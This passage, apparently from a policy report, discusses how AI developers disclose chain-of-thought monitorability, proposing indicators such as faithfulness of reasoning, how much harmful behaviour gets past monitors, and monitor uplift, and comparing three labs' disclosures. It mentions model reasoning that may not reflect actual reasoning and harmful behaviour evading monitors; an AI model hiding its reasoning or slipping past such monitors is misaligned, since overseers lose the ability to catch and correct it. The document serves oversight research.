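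Developers have decent reasons for keeping the raw reasoning private. It sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out, and competitors could use it to train their own models. The second reason is now weaker. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained a small open model on the visible outputs and reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The small model's success rate rose from 7% to 48% on one set of tasks and from 3% to 28% on another. Hiding the raw reasoning didn't prevent this copying, though access to it might have helped the small model more.

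As a compromise, Davies and Bearman suggest that developers give the raw text to qualified outsiders such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the company. Several developers already shared raw reasoning with METR in a pilot earlier in 2026. Google DeepMind says it may grant such access where this is proportionate to a specific purpose.

They also propose five indicators that developers should report. They compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and gave all three the same marks.

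| Indicator | What it would tell outsiders | Disclosure by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Access to raw reasoning and design details | Whether the model still needs to reason in text | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the text, from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the model's reasoning | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor | Partial |
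| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full |

Companies with identical marks differ in what they report and how they test it. DeepMind reports how readable its models' reasoning is in the form that Davies and Bearman recommend, but doesn't regularly report faithfulness in its safety reports. Anthropic and OpenAI report faithfulness but test it differently. A company can earn "partial" by covering only one kind of task or by publishing a summary instead of the data.

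Even the full disclosures on uplift don't allow a fair ranking, because the companies use different tasks and measures. A falling uplift score could mean either that the reasoning has become less informative, which is bad, or that monitors have become better at judging actions, which is good. Readers need the monitors' separate scores with and without the reasoning to tell which.

The companies would be easier to compare if they used common tests. OpenAI released most of its monitorability test sets, and the code for scoring them, with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Other developers can now run the same tests, but outsiders can do so only on models whose reasoning they can read.

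Publishing bad results does not guarantee that a developer will fix the problem. OpenAI released Astra despite considerable criticism of its monitorability, and Davies and Bearman accept that reputational pressure may not be enough. Access to the raw text would at least let outsiders choose their own hints and judges. Without it, if a developer's tests gave 68% with one judge and 99% with another, outsiders might see only the 99%.
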